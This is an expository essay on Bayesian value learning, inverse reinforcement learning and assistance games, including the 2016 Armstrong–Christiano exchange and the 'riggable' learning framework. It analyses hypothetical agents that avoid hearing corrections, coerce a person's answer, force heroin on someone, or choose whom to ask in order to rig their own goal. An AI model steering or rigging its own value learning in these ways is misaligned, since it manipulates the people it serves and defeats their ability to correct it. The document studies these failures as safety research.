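# When to abandon Bayesian value learning: explicit models of human values, policy-level and non-Bayesian alternatives, and the justification each needs

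## What Bayesian value learning is and what its alternatives replace

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. Bayesian value learning treats what a person wants as a hidden quantity. The designer chooses a starting probability distribution over the things the person might value and an assumption about how values produce behaviour. The system revises the distribution as it observes what the person does and says, and takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs.

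Several proposals in AI safety leave out some part of Bayesian value learning. Some learn which actions people endorse without working out the values behind them. Others specify an updating rule directly, fit a single best estimate, or stop maximising expected value. To judge any of these proposals, we need to know what the missing part did and whether something else now has to do it.

The case for learning values starts from the fact that hand-written objectives can fail badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Bayesian approach as a way to implement three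 principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### Reward functions, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Most of this work describes a person or machine as acting in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, to represent what someone wants. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A policy gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state.

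Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This suits chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), but nobody has a comparable formula for scrambling an egg.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended IRL for learning a skill by watching an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also found a problem that remains in the field, which is that many reward functions make any given policy optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal). To choose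 among them, they used a heuristic that picks the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

In its simplest form, imitation learning uses no reward function and learns a policy directly from recorded pairs of situation and action, so that the system acts as the demonstrator did. When this is done by plain supervised learning, it is called behavioural cloning. Usage of the term "apprenticeship learning" varies. Bajgar and colleagues reserve it for an intermediate approach, in which the system infers a reward function and then computes a policy from it, while Rawat and Rust list it as another name for imitation learning.

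### The Bayesian recipe

Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a typical IRL problem doesn't contain enough information to identify a single reward function, so the output should be a probability distribution over reward functions.

Bayesian value learning begins with a prior, P(R), which gives each candidate reward function R a probability before any evidence arrives. Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. A uniform prior suits a designer who has no idea which rewards are likely, and a prior that peaks at zero suits problems in which most states have rewards near zero. For a dungeon-exploring game, they built a prior meant to capture how similar states tend to have similar rewards.

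Next comes the human model, the assumed link from values to behaviour, which in Bayesian terms is the likelihood. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: the person can pick any action, but picks better ones more often. Write Q*(s, a) for the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

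where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and behaviour carries no information. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best action. Neither extreme is good for learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied an equivalent parameter in a simulated navigation task and found that the robot's losses were smallest at intermediate settings, because a robot that expects perfect behaviour cannot tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best route.

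The formula is older than IRL. Rawat and Rust trace it to economic models of choice from the 1970s and 1980s, in which a person always takes the best action but part of the reward is visible only to them. If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look exactly like noisy rationality to an outsider. So the "noise" may be mistakes, or it may be good reasons that the observer can't see. The difference may not matter much for an economist predicting behaviour, but it matters for a machine acting on someone's behalf, because the machine should correct the person's mistakes and respect their hidden reasons.

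Bayes' theorem then combines the prior P(R) with the likelihood P(D | R). The posterior P(R | D), the probability of a reward function R given the observed choices D, is proportional to their product. If the person's policy stays the same throughout, P(D | R) is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices.

The last step is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is the policy that is optimal for the posterior average of the reward functions, so there is no need to plan for each candidate separately. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so averaging its values under the candidates gives the same result as computing its value under the average reward function.

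### A worked example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who needs paperclips and staples and a robot that can help make them. The person puts weight θ, between 0 and 1, on paperclips, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. In one turn the person can make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. In the original, θ can take any value in the range. Suppose instead that θ is either 0.7 (the person leans towards paperclips) or 0.3 (towards staples), that both are equally likely initially, and that β = 0.5.

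The person makes two paperclips. If θ = 0.7, the person's three options are worth 1.4, 1 and 0.6. Multiplying these values by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 2.01, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 5.01, so the probability of this choice is 2.01/5.01, or 40%. If θ = 0.3, two paperclips are worth 0.6, and the probability is 27%. The posterior probability of θ = 0.7 is therefore 0.40/(0.40 + 0.27), about 60%. The person makes two paperclips again, and repeating the calculation from 60% gives 69%.

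| Choices seen so far | Probability that θ = 0.7 | Expected value of 90 paperclips | Expected value of 50 of each | Expected value of 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45.0 | 50 | 45.0 |
| Two paperclips, once | 60% | 48.6 | 50 | 41.4 |
| Two paperclips, twice | 69% | 51.8 | 50 | 38.2 |

After the first choice the robot still makes 50 of each. After the second it switches to 90 paperclips.

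A robot that kept only the more likely hypothesis would have switched one step earlier, because at θ = 0.7 the 90 paperclips are worth 63. But it would have taken a 40% risk that the person prefers staples, in which case the paperclips would be worth 27 and the mixed batch 50. The result also depends on β. At β = 1, one choice moves the posterior to 69%, which took two choices before, and two identical choices are far too little data to determine β.

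### Why infer rewards at all

A machine that only needs to act well could copy a person's policy without learning their values. Ramachandran and Amir, following Ng and Russell, argue for learning the reward function instead because it is generally the most compact, robust and transferable description of a task. To send a robot to a certain room, a reward function needs only one high number at the destination, whereas a policy needs an instruction for every place the robot might be. If someone puts up a wall, those instructions go out of date, but the robot can compute a new policy from the same reward function.

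Economists rely on the same argument. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to predict behaviour under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

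Another reason for AI systems to learn people's values rather than copy their behavior is that people and AI systems rarely have the same actions available. Steinhardt and Evans note that transferring a policy from one to the other is hard even when the tasks are similar, such as driving a car in the 1930s and operating a self-driving car in 2016. Rohin Shah adds, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, that imitation can at best match human performance. A system that learned what people care about could exceed human performance if it were better than they are at bringing it about.

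All of this assumes that the system has found the right reward function. It may not have, either because different reward functions fit every possible observation equally well (unidentifiability) or because none of the models the learner considers captures the true link from values to behaviour (misspecification). These errors are more serious when the reward function is meant to transfer to new situations, since a wrong one can reproduce familiar behaviour perfectly and still fail there.

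### Assistance games

In standard IRL, the person acts as if alone while the machine watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults with this. The first is that a robot that infers someone wants coffee, and adopts the inferred reward function as its own, tries to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, more fundamental fault is that the machine assumes the person is acting efficiently, so it can't account for teaching. A good teacher would explain the steps of making coffee and point out where the spare beans are, even though this is a less efficient way to make a cup.

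"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" introduced the CIRL game, also called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes, though both players know the prior over it. Because the robot receives the human's actual reward, it benefits from learning about θ, and the human benefits from teaching it.

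The paperclip game shows the difference when θ can again take any value from 0 to 1. A human who acts as if alone makes one of each item only when θ is exactly 0.5. In optimal joint play, the human does so whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, giving up a little immediate reward to show the robot that a mixture is wanted. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot also did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations.

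An assistance game keeps every part of the Bayesian method but relies more on the model of the human. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it has just seen. When the human in the paperclip game chooses one of each item, the robot should infer that θ is exactly 0.5 if the human is ignoring it, but only that θ is somewhere near 0.5 if the human is teaching it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) names two main obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings, which are the need for an accurate human model and the difficulty of making decisions under uncertainty about the reward.

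### Values or policies, posterior or point estimate

Bayesian value learning involves two separate decisions. One is whether the system learns a representation of values or a policy. The other is how much uncertainty it keeps, which can be a full posterior or something less. All four combinations of these choices exist.

Ramachandran and Amir's method represents values explicitly and keeps the posterior. Their algorithm draws samples from the posterior, and checking each candidate reward function requires solving a planning problem to work out how someone with that reward function would behave. This takes so much computation that for years such methods could handle only small problems. Bajgar and colleagues reduce the computation by learning a distribution over the Q* values first, because computing a reward from Q* takes one step, whereas computing Q* from a reward requires planning. Theirs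 is the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, and they tested it on two Atari games, among other tasks. Poor scaling is therefore a weaker reason for dropping the posterior than it was, though two Atari games are far simpler than the full range of what a person might want.

A system can also represent values but keep only one estimate of them. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the most probable reward function (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) and show that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to doing the same. For example, Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a prior that peaks sharply at zero, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. A designer who drops the posterior therefore still needs a prior, and may be assuming one without noticing.

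The large practical successes of IRL use a single estimate of the reward function rather than a full posterior. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent. For a single decision with no chance to learn more, such a system may lose nothing by omitting the posterior, since the posterior-mean reward function is enough to act on and is itself a single estimate (though not always the most probable one, as the robot that switched too early shows). The full posterior is useful when the system can ask questions and needs to choose which ones, or when its designer wants to give bad outcomes more weight than an average does.

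Bayesian inference does not require a reward function. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) puts the prior on policies, favouring those that use fewer and simpler feature-detecting programs. The likelihood of a policy is the probability that someone following it would have produced the demonstrations, and the system takes the action with the highest average probability under the posterior. Keeping the whole posterior gave modest gains over keeping only the most probable policy.

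The imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also keeps a posterior over the demonstrator's possible policies, but acts on it cautiously. At each step it considers the most probable policies and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. For example, if one policy gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 40% of the time, and asks the remaining 10%. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with easily offended clients and about half a million candidate policies, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. The method's guarantees require the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidates,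 but don't require the demonstrator to be rational or to pursue any goal.

Behavioural cloning is the clearest example of learning a policy without a posterior, and it is the easiest of the four to build. A known weakness is that each mistake can lead the policy into situations the demonstrator never met. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that if the policy errs at a rate of ε per action in the situations the demonstrator does meet, its error over T steps can be as high as T²ε.

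| | Keeps a posterior | Keeps a single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Represents values | Ramachandran and Amir | Choi and Kim |
| Learns a policy | Cohen and colleagues | Behavioural cloning |

### Two senses of "model-based"

In value learning, an approach is model-based if it represents a person's values explicitly and models how those values produce the person's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the same term refers to a model of the environment. Rawat and Rust define a method as model-based if it requires the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and model-free if it doesn't.

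A method can be model-based in either sense without being model-based in the other. AlphaZero, the board-game program, plans with the rules of the game, so it has a model of its environment, but it has no model of anyone's values. Laidlaw and colleagues train some of their assistants with a standard model-free algorithm, but do so inside an assistance game that has an explicit goal and an explicit human model.

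### What a proposal can leave out

A proposal can depart from Bayesian value learning at four points. It can drop the assumption that the person already has fixed, hidden values, which the system learns about from evidence and does not change by acting. Its designer then has to explain what the system is supposed to learn instead, and what stops the system from influencing what it learns.

An alternative to Bayesian value learning can drop the human model and learn directly from demonstrations or approval. It still requires some assumption about people, since someone has to decide whose behaviour is worth copying and under what conditions, but that assumption need not cover how values turn into actions.

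An alternative to Bayesian value learning can replace the posterior with a single estimate. How much is lost depends on whether the system will have further chances to learn. An alternative can also keep the posterior but replace expected-value maximisation, the rule that turns beliefs into actions. Bajgar and colleagues allow for this when they mention policies that do well by a risk-averse criterion rather than on average. Such a rule changes how the system acts on its beliefs but leaves the prior and the human model unchanged.

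## The 2016 exchange between Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano

In September 2016 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a short critique of inverse reinforcement learning on an AI safety research forum. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that an agent doing ordinary Bayesian updating would not behave as Armstrong feared, and that anyone who wants to leave the Bayesian approach should explain why. They disagreed over the assumption that a person's values already exist when the agent starts to act, so the agent can learn about them but can't change them.

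### Why an agent might steer its own learning

Armstrong's critique, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), starts with how these methods model the human. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes little about the person except that they know the reward function. Standard IRL provides even less, only an expert's policy or some examples of behaviour. Some researchers had added random noise to the behaviour, but Armstrong thought this far too simple to cover the ways people are irrational.

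Armstrong argued that a gap in the agent's model of humans becomes dangerous when the agent's goal depends on what it learns. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what they do, could get a person to confirm, in words or actions, that they want whatever is easiest to provide. Armstrong did not think giving the agent several candidate models of human irrationality would help. The agent would steer the choice between the models in the same way, and would define terms such as "bias" in whatever way made its goal easier to reach.

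Armstrong had illustrated the point a day earlier in *Learning values versus learning knowledge*. An AI system that talks to people will probably form an accurate concept of a chocolate bar, because accuracy can only help it. But if someone programs the system to make chocolate bars and leaves it to complete the definition, a loose definition makes the task easier. The system might then count any collection of more than one atom as a chocolate bar, while keeping a separate, accurate concept for talking to people. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described the underlying problem as a conflict between following one's current values and learning one's future ones.

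The 2016 post also made two complaints that don't involve manipulation. An agent could fit a terrible model to people, for example by treating the hypothalamus as the person and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. It would also have to settle questions that people haven't settled themselves, such as how to weigh what they say they want against what their choices reveal. Christiano mostly objected to the claim about manipulation.

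### The delivery robot

Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of an assistance game that would manipulate people in this way. He also linked to an essay of his that survives on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the essay, a robot has to deliver an item from a store and is unsure where the customer wants it. It assigns 60% probability to the customer's home and 40% to their office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route to the home passes a restaurant where the customer is having lunch, and the customer will say so if they see the robot going the wrong way.

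A badly designed robot avoids the restaurant. Suppose it judges every plan by its current estimate of the reward, which is 0.6 for delivering to the home and 0.4 for the office. If it stays out of sight, it delivers to the home and expects 0.6. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the customer redirects it to the office, so it expects only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot would therefore accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.08 to avoid hearing where the item should go.

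Christiano knew of two remedies. One is for the robot to learn people's preferences about how it does its job, since most customers would say that it shouldn't dodge them. Christiano's own proposal, the approval-directed agent, does this. The other remedy is Bayesian. The designer chooses a joint probability distribution over everything the robot might observe and everything the customer might want. The robot then values each outcome using the beliefs it would hold after all its observations, including future ones, so an office delivery is worth 1 whenever the customer has asked for it. Passing the restaurant is worth 1 and staying out of sight is worth 0.6, so the robot goes past the restaurant to get information, just as it would check a map.

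Armstrong replied that this solved only the simpler of two problems. Write u for the reward function that favours home delivery and v for the one that favours the office. The robot can be given the combined objective

w = I_u · u + I_v · v, with I_u + I_v = 1

The indicator function I_u equals 1 if home delivery turns out to be the right goal and 0 otherwise. A robot with this objective has no reason to avoid correction, because w already covers both answers. But how the robot learns depends on how the designer defines the indicators. Armstrong supposed that I_u equals 1 if the customer says "home delivery" when asked, and that going to the office takes more energy, which the robot tries to save.

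If the extra energy lowers the reward by 0.2, a robot that asks honestly has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. A robot that forces the customer to say "home delivery" gets 1 every time, so forcing the answer is the better plan.

Armstrong had described both problems in *Cake, or death!* (2012). An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value giving people cake or giving them death, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. In the harder version, the agent has worked out that its programmer would answer "cake", but its beliefs about the right goal change only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will make one cake, with a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give each goal a 50% chance and produce three deaths, with an expected value of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong argued that this happens because the agent's beliefs about its goal change when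 it gets an answer but not when it learns what the answer would be.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian agent cannot keep its beliefs apart in this way. For any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

The left side is the agent's present belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs it might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It means that nobody can devise an investigation that they expect to raise their confidence in a fixed claim, though they can expect an investigation to make them more certain about which answer is right.

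Christiano pointed out in his reply that value learning obeys this rule as long as the person's values are not an effect of the agent's actions, for instance because the person had them before the agent first acted. He said that people usually assume the values meet this condition. In the natural model, both the customer's hidden preferences and the robot's actions influence what the customer says. If the robot forces the customer to say "home delivery", a robot with a correct model of this kind attributes the words to the force and learns nothing about where the item should go. Armstrong's indicator leaves out the hidden preferences, so the words themselves determine the goal.

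Christiano then made three demands of anyone who gives up the assumption of fixed, hidden values:

- They should say why they are giving it up.
- They should say so openly if the alternative is only a fallback, in case the Bayesian approach turns out to be prohibitively difficult.
- They should explain why the alternative is any better, since Armstrong's proposals had "most of the same technical requirements" and didn't look any easier to implement.

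Christiano doubted that the alternative would be easier, because to define the indicator function I_u, a designer has to say which observations show that the customer wants home delivery. The customer might be joking, have misheard the question, or be afraid of the robot. Christiano asked how Armstrong could handle these possibilities except by writing down a probabilistic model and conditioning it on the observations, which the Bayesian approach already does.

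Armstrong answered the first two demands directly. He said he was avoiding the Bayesian approach because he had not "seen a decent Bayesian approach proposed", not because he was looking for extra options. He said it was hard to ensure that the agent's actions don't affect the values it is learning, and that most proposals for value learning failed to do so. He was fairly sure that approval-based methods failed too.

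He also thought that conservation of expected evidence was too weak a safeguard. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, had given a counterexample, crediting the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor with help. An agent considers two goals equally likely and chooses between them based on how people answer a question. It could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other. The agent's expected belief would stay at 50%, which satisfies conservation of expected evidence, but nobody wants the agent to do this.

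The counterexample works against a rule that takes answers at face value, but not against an agent with a correct causal model of fixed values. That agent would learn nothing from an answer produced by random rewiring, because the answer is no evidence of what the person wanted beforehand. In later work, Armstrong calls a learning process riggable if it violates conservation of expected evidence, and uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that the agent cannot change.

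Christiano partly agreed with Armstrong's answer. He thought it was very difficult to specify how observations depend on preferences, and was sceptical that anyone could do it. But IRL and Armstrong's own proposals both seemed to him to assume such a specification. If Armstrong's complaint was that nobody could write a good enough human model, Christiano wanted him to say so, since that would be a much more direct criticism of IRL. Armstrong never showed that his indicator functions would be easier to specify than a human model, so he did not meet the third demand.

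### Taylor's heroin example

Armstrong maintained that an assistance game could still go wrong. If an agent forcibly gave someone heroin and the person then confirmed that they wanted it, the agent would conclude that they valued heroin. Taylor tested this with a numerical example in the same discussion.

The agent starts with a 40% probability that the person likes heroin. Receiving heroin has a utility of 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and going without has a utility of 0 in both cases. After the agent gives or withholds the heroin, the person says whether they like it. Under the agent's human model, this report is correct 80% of the time.

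Under this model, the probability of a "yes" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A "yes" would raise the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32/0.44, or 73%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.08/0.56, or 14%. Weighted by the probability of each report, these average 40%, as they must. The expected utility of giving the heroin is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so the agent doesn't give it. It would learn just as much from the person's report whether or not it gave the heroin.

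Taylor accepted that if an agent had already given someone heroin, the person's requests for more would mislead it. But an agent with this model doesn't foresee that heroin will change the person's answer, so it has no reason to give them heroin in order to change it.

Armstrong replied that he was allowing the agent to foresee it. Taylor then worked out what sort of agent could foresee the effect and still be misled by it. It would need two models. One, Q, contains the prior and the assumption that reports are 80% reliable, and the agent uses it to infer what the person wants. The other, P, predicts what the person will actually say. With h for the report and U for a possible utility function, the agent scores an action a as

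score(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U Q(U | h, a) U(a)

where U(a) is the utility of what the action brings about. P determines which report the agent expects, and Q determines what the agent will make of it.

Suppose P correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say "yes". Under Q, a "yes" is still 80% reliable, so the agent expects to end up 73% sure that the person likes heroin. The score for giving it is 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, which is higher than the 0 for leaving the person alone. The agent expects its own action to raise its belief from 40% to 73%, which violates conservation of expected evidence. The score is positive whenever P assigns "yes" a probability above 61%.

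| What the agent assumes about a person given heroin | Expected chance of "yes" | Belief that they like it, after a "yes" | Score for giving heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model: reports are 80% reliable | 44% | 73% | −1 |
| One model: everyone says "yes" | 100% | 40% | −1 |
| Two models: everyone says "yes", but reports count as 80% reliable | 100% | 73% | about +2.3 |

The agent gives the person heroin only when it forecasts the answer with one model and interprets it with a conflicting one. The middle row shows that better prediction does not cause this, because an agent that knows heroin makes everyone say "yes", and uses this knowledge to interpret the report, treats the "yes" as no evidence. The mistaken belief that reports are 80% reliable is also harmless by itself here.

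Taylor said this two-model design was inconsistent with the literature on IRL and assistance games, and she knew of nobody who had advocated it. Christiano argued more generally that if an agent treats a statement it has forced as evidence, this is because its model leaves out its own influence on the statement, so it won't try to use that influence. He could see only two ways to get manipulation. The designer could write the updating rule directly instead of deriving it from a model, or could specify a model in which the agent's actions cause the person's preferences.

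Splitting the work between two parts is less odd in practice than it looked in this discussion. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike, Brown and others, presented a method for training systems that separates learning the goal from learning how to achieve it. This differs from Taylor's P and Q because the part that learns to act need not predict what people will say. But unlike a single Bayesian model, a design with separate parts doesn't guarantee that the parts share one set of beliefs.

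Rohin Shah made a similar distinction when the argument resumed in 2020, in a comment on Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. He agreed that if one system estimates what people want by a fixed rule and another acts to score well by that estimate, the second system's best policy is to rig the estimate. An assistance game is supposed to produce one system that does both jobs, so that the part estimating preferences has all the information that the part choosing actions has.

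### When the model assumes people are rational

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. He had in mind an agent that assumes people always take the best action and considers utility functions complicated enough to make this assumption fit their behavior. For example, people seek out heroin if someone has forced it on them and avoid it otherwise, so such an agent can conclude that they like heroin when someone forces it on them.

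He turned this into a formal example in *Heroin model* (2016). The AI either forces heroin on a person or doesn't. The person then does one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. Simple utility functions give the person the same attitude in both situations, and compound ones make the attitude depend on what the AI did. The AI starts with a 45% probability that the person mildly dislikes heroin and 45% that they strongly dislike it. Even if it gives the remaining 10% to a strong liking, the expected utility of forcing the drug is 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and the expected utility of not forcing it is +1.15, so the AI doesn't force it.

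Before it has to act, the AI then learns that a person forced to take heroin will strongly seek more, and that a person left alone will mildly avoid it. Only one utility function on its list fits a rational person who behaves like this, and that function gives 2 if the AI forces the drug on the person and 1 if it doesn't. The AI therefore forces the drug, although it has a single model and treats the person's utility function as a fixed historical fact.

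More information made this AI behave worse, and further observation wouldn't correct it. Any behaviour is compatible with perfect rationality if the utility function is complicated enough, which is also the starting point for the impossibility results on inferring values from behaviour. Taylor raised a related worry that people might like apples, or might irrationally act as if they did, and that we might be unable to distinguish the two with any amount of data.

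However, the numbers in Armstrong's example depend on a hidden choice about which utility functions to include. A commenter on *Heroin model* observed that the person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how much they like being forced compared with not being forced. Subtracting 4 from the utility of everything that happens after the drug is forced would leave the person's behaviour unchanged, but forcing it would then be worth −2, so the AI wouldn't do it. The example leaves out such utility functions.

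Armstrong answered that utility functions need a common scale before they can be compared, and that he had taken the strong craving as evidence of high utility after the drug. The commenter asked why the craving wasn't evidence of low utility when the person went without. Armstrong called this a good point. The commenter also suggested that an agent could compare the two situations by seeing whether people try to bring one of them about. By that test, if someone fights off the needle, that is evidence against forcing it on them, even for an AI that assumes people are rational. This weakens Armstrong's specific result, but his general point holds, because a wrong model of humans can still lead a consistent Bayesian agent to a harmful conclusion.

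Whether to call this manipulation depends on what the agent is trying to change. Taylor's two-model agent gives someone heroin because doing so will change what it concludes about them. The AI in Armstrong's formal example has already reached its conclusion and gives the person what it wrongly believes they want. Armstrong acknowledged this difference, writing that the AI treats the person's utility as an unchanging fact under its own model and behaves as if it were manipulating them only under the true model. The AI is therefore misreading the person, which is no better for them but needs a different remedy. The two-model agent stops misbehaving if it uses one model for both jobs, whereas the AI that misreads people needs a better account of how they behave under force.

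Armstrong had also given Christiano the example of a person forced at gunpoint to report that they are maximally happy. He wrote that a sensible model would treat the report as a lie, while one that assumes rationality would imply that people really like being threatened. But a perfectly rational person would also lie to avoid being shot. The absurd conclusion follows only if the model also assumes that people's reports are always true, an assumption that is separate from rationality and easier to drop.

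In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), Armstrong went further, arguing that being Bayesian makes the problem worse. A non-Bayesian agent could follow a rule to draw no conclusions from anything forced on people. A Bayesian agent in an assistance game has to find a reward function that explains how people would behave after being forced to take heroin, even if it has never seen this happen.

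But a designer can write the same rule into a Bayesian human model. *Heroin model* contains such a model, in which a person forced to take heroin seeks more of it whatever their original values were. Seeking more heroin then has the same probability under every hypothesis about those values, so Bayes' theorem leaves the agent's beliefs about them unchanged. The designer has to define force and consent in either version, which Armstrong described as the fundamental problem. The heroin examples therefore count against assuming that people are rational, but they don't show that dropping Bayesian updating would make a better assumption easier to write.

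Shah largely agreed with *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* in his reply. He agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". He had meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig its learning relative to the prior that the game assumes. This doesn't protect the designer from a prior that leads to bad behaviour.

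### Improving the model or abandoning it

Near the end of the discussion, Christiano asked Armstrong what kind of object Q was supposed to be. If Q predicts observations from preferences, the agent could also use it for planning and would not need P. If Q is a bad model, the agent will perform badly whatever else the designer adds, so the designer has to improve the model or give up on model-based value learning.

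Some of those involved were already trying to improve the model. A commenter who had talked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop assistance games, reported that Hadfield-Menell planned to study agents that consider joint hypotheses about a person's reward function and their psychology. By 2020 Armstrong wanted something similar. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he wrote that a prior over preferences is of little use alone, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in knowing how to update it. He asked for a joint prior over people's reward functions and their policies, which would cover both the preferences and how to update beliefs about them. This is a more demanding version of Bayesian value learning, and it still needs assumptions about human error that behaviour alone can't establish.

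Christiano was more hopeful about the other option, learning how people want the robot to go about its work. In his essay on Arbital, he found the Bayesian remedy for the delivery robot more intuitively attractive and relatively easy to implement in simple domains, but much harder when the robot can't compute the posterior over what people want. The other option seemed to him more ad hoc and less principled, but very easy to adapt to systems with limited memory and approximate inference.

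## The career-advice model: learning rules that an agent can influence

The 2016 dispute left open which learning rules an agent can steer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) answered this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* with a formal model of an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child adopts it as their goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so a child who adopts it gets a reward of 10, while a child who adopts medicine gets 1. A child who maximises reward would therefore prefer to hear "banker".

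### Three kinds of learning process

A history h is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. The child can ask either parent and hear either answer, so there are four possible histories. An environment μ determines how the world responds to each action, which here means what each parent would say if asked. The agent has a prior ξ over environments.

A learning process ρ is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) once the history h is complete. This definition is broad enough to cover even an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it back.

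A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the history serves only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be some distribution η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The last factor is ordinary Bayesian updating about which environment the agent is in.

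Unriggability is a weaker condition. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and if the same holds from any point partway through a history. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions. No plan moves the goal in a direction that the agent can predict. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

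The child's rule, "adopt whatever the parent says", can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
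| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a single fact to discover, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If they disagree and the child knows what each will say, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

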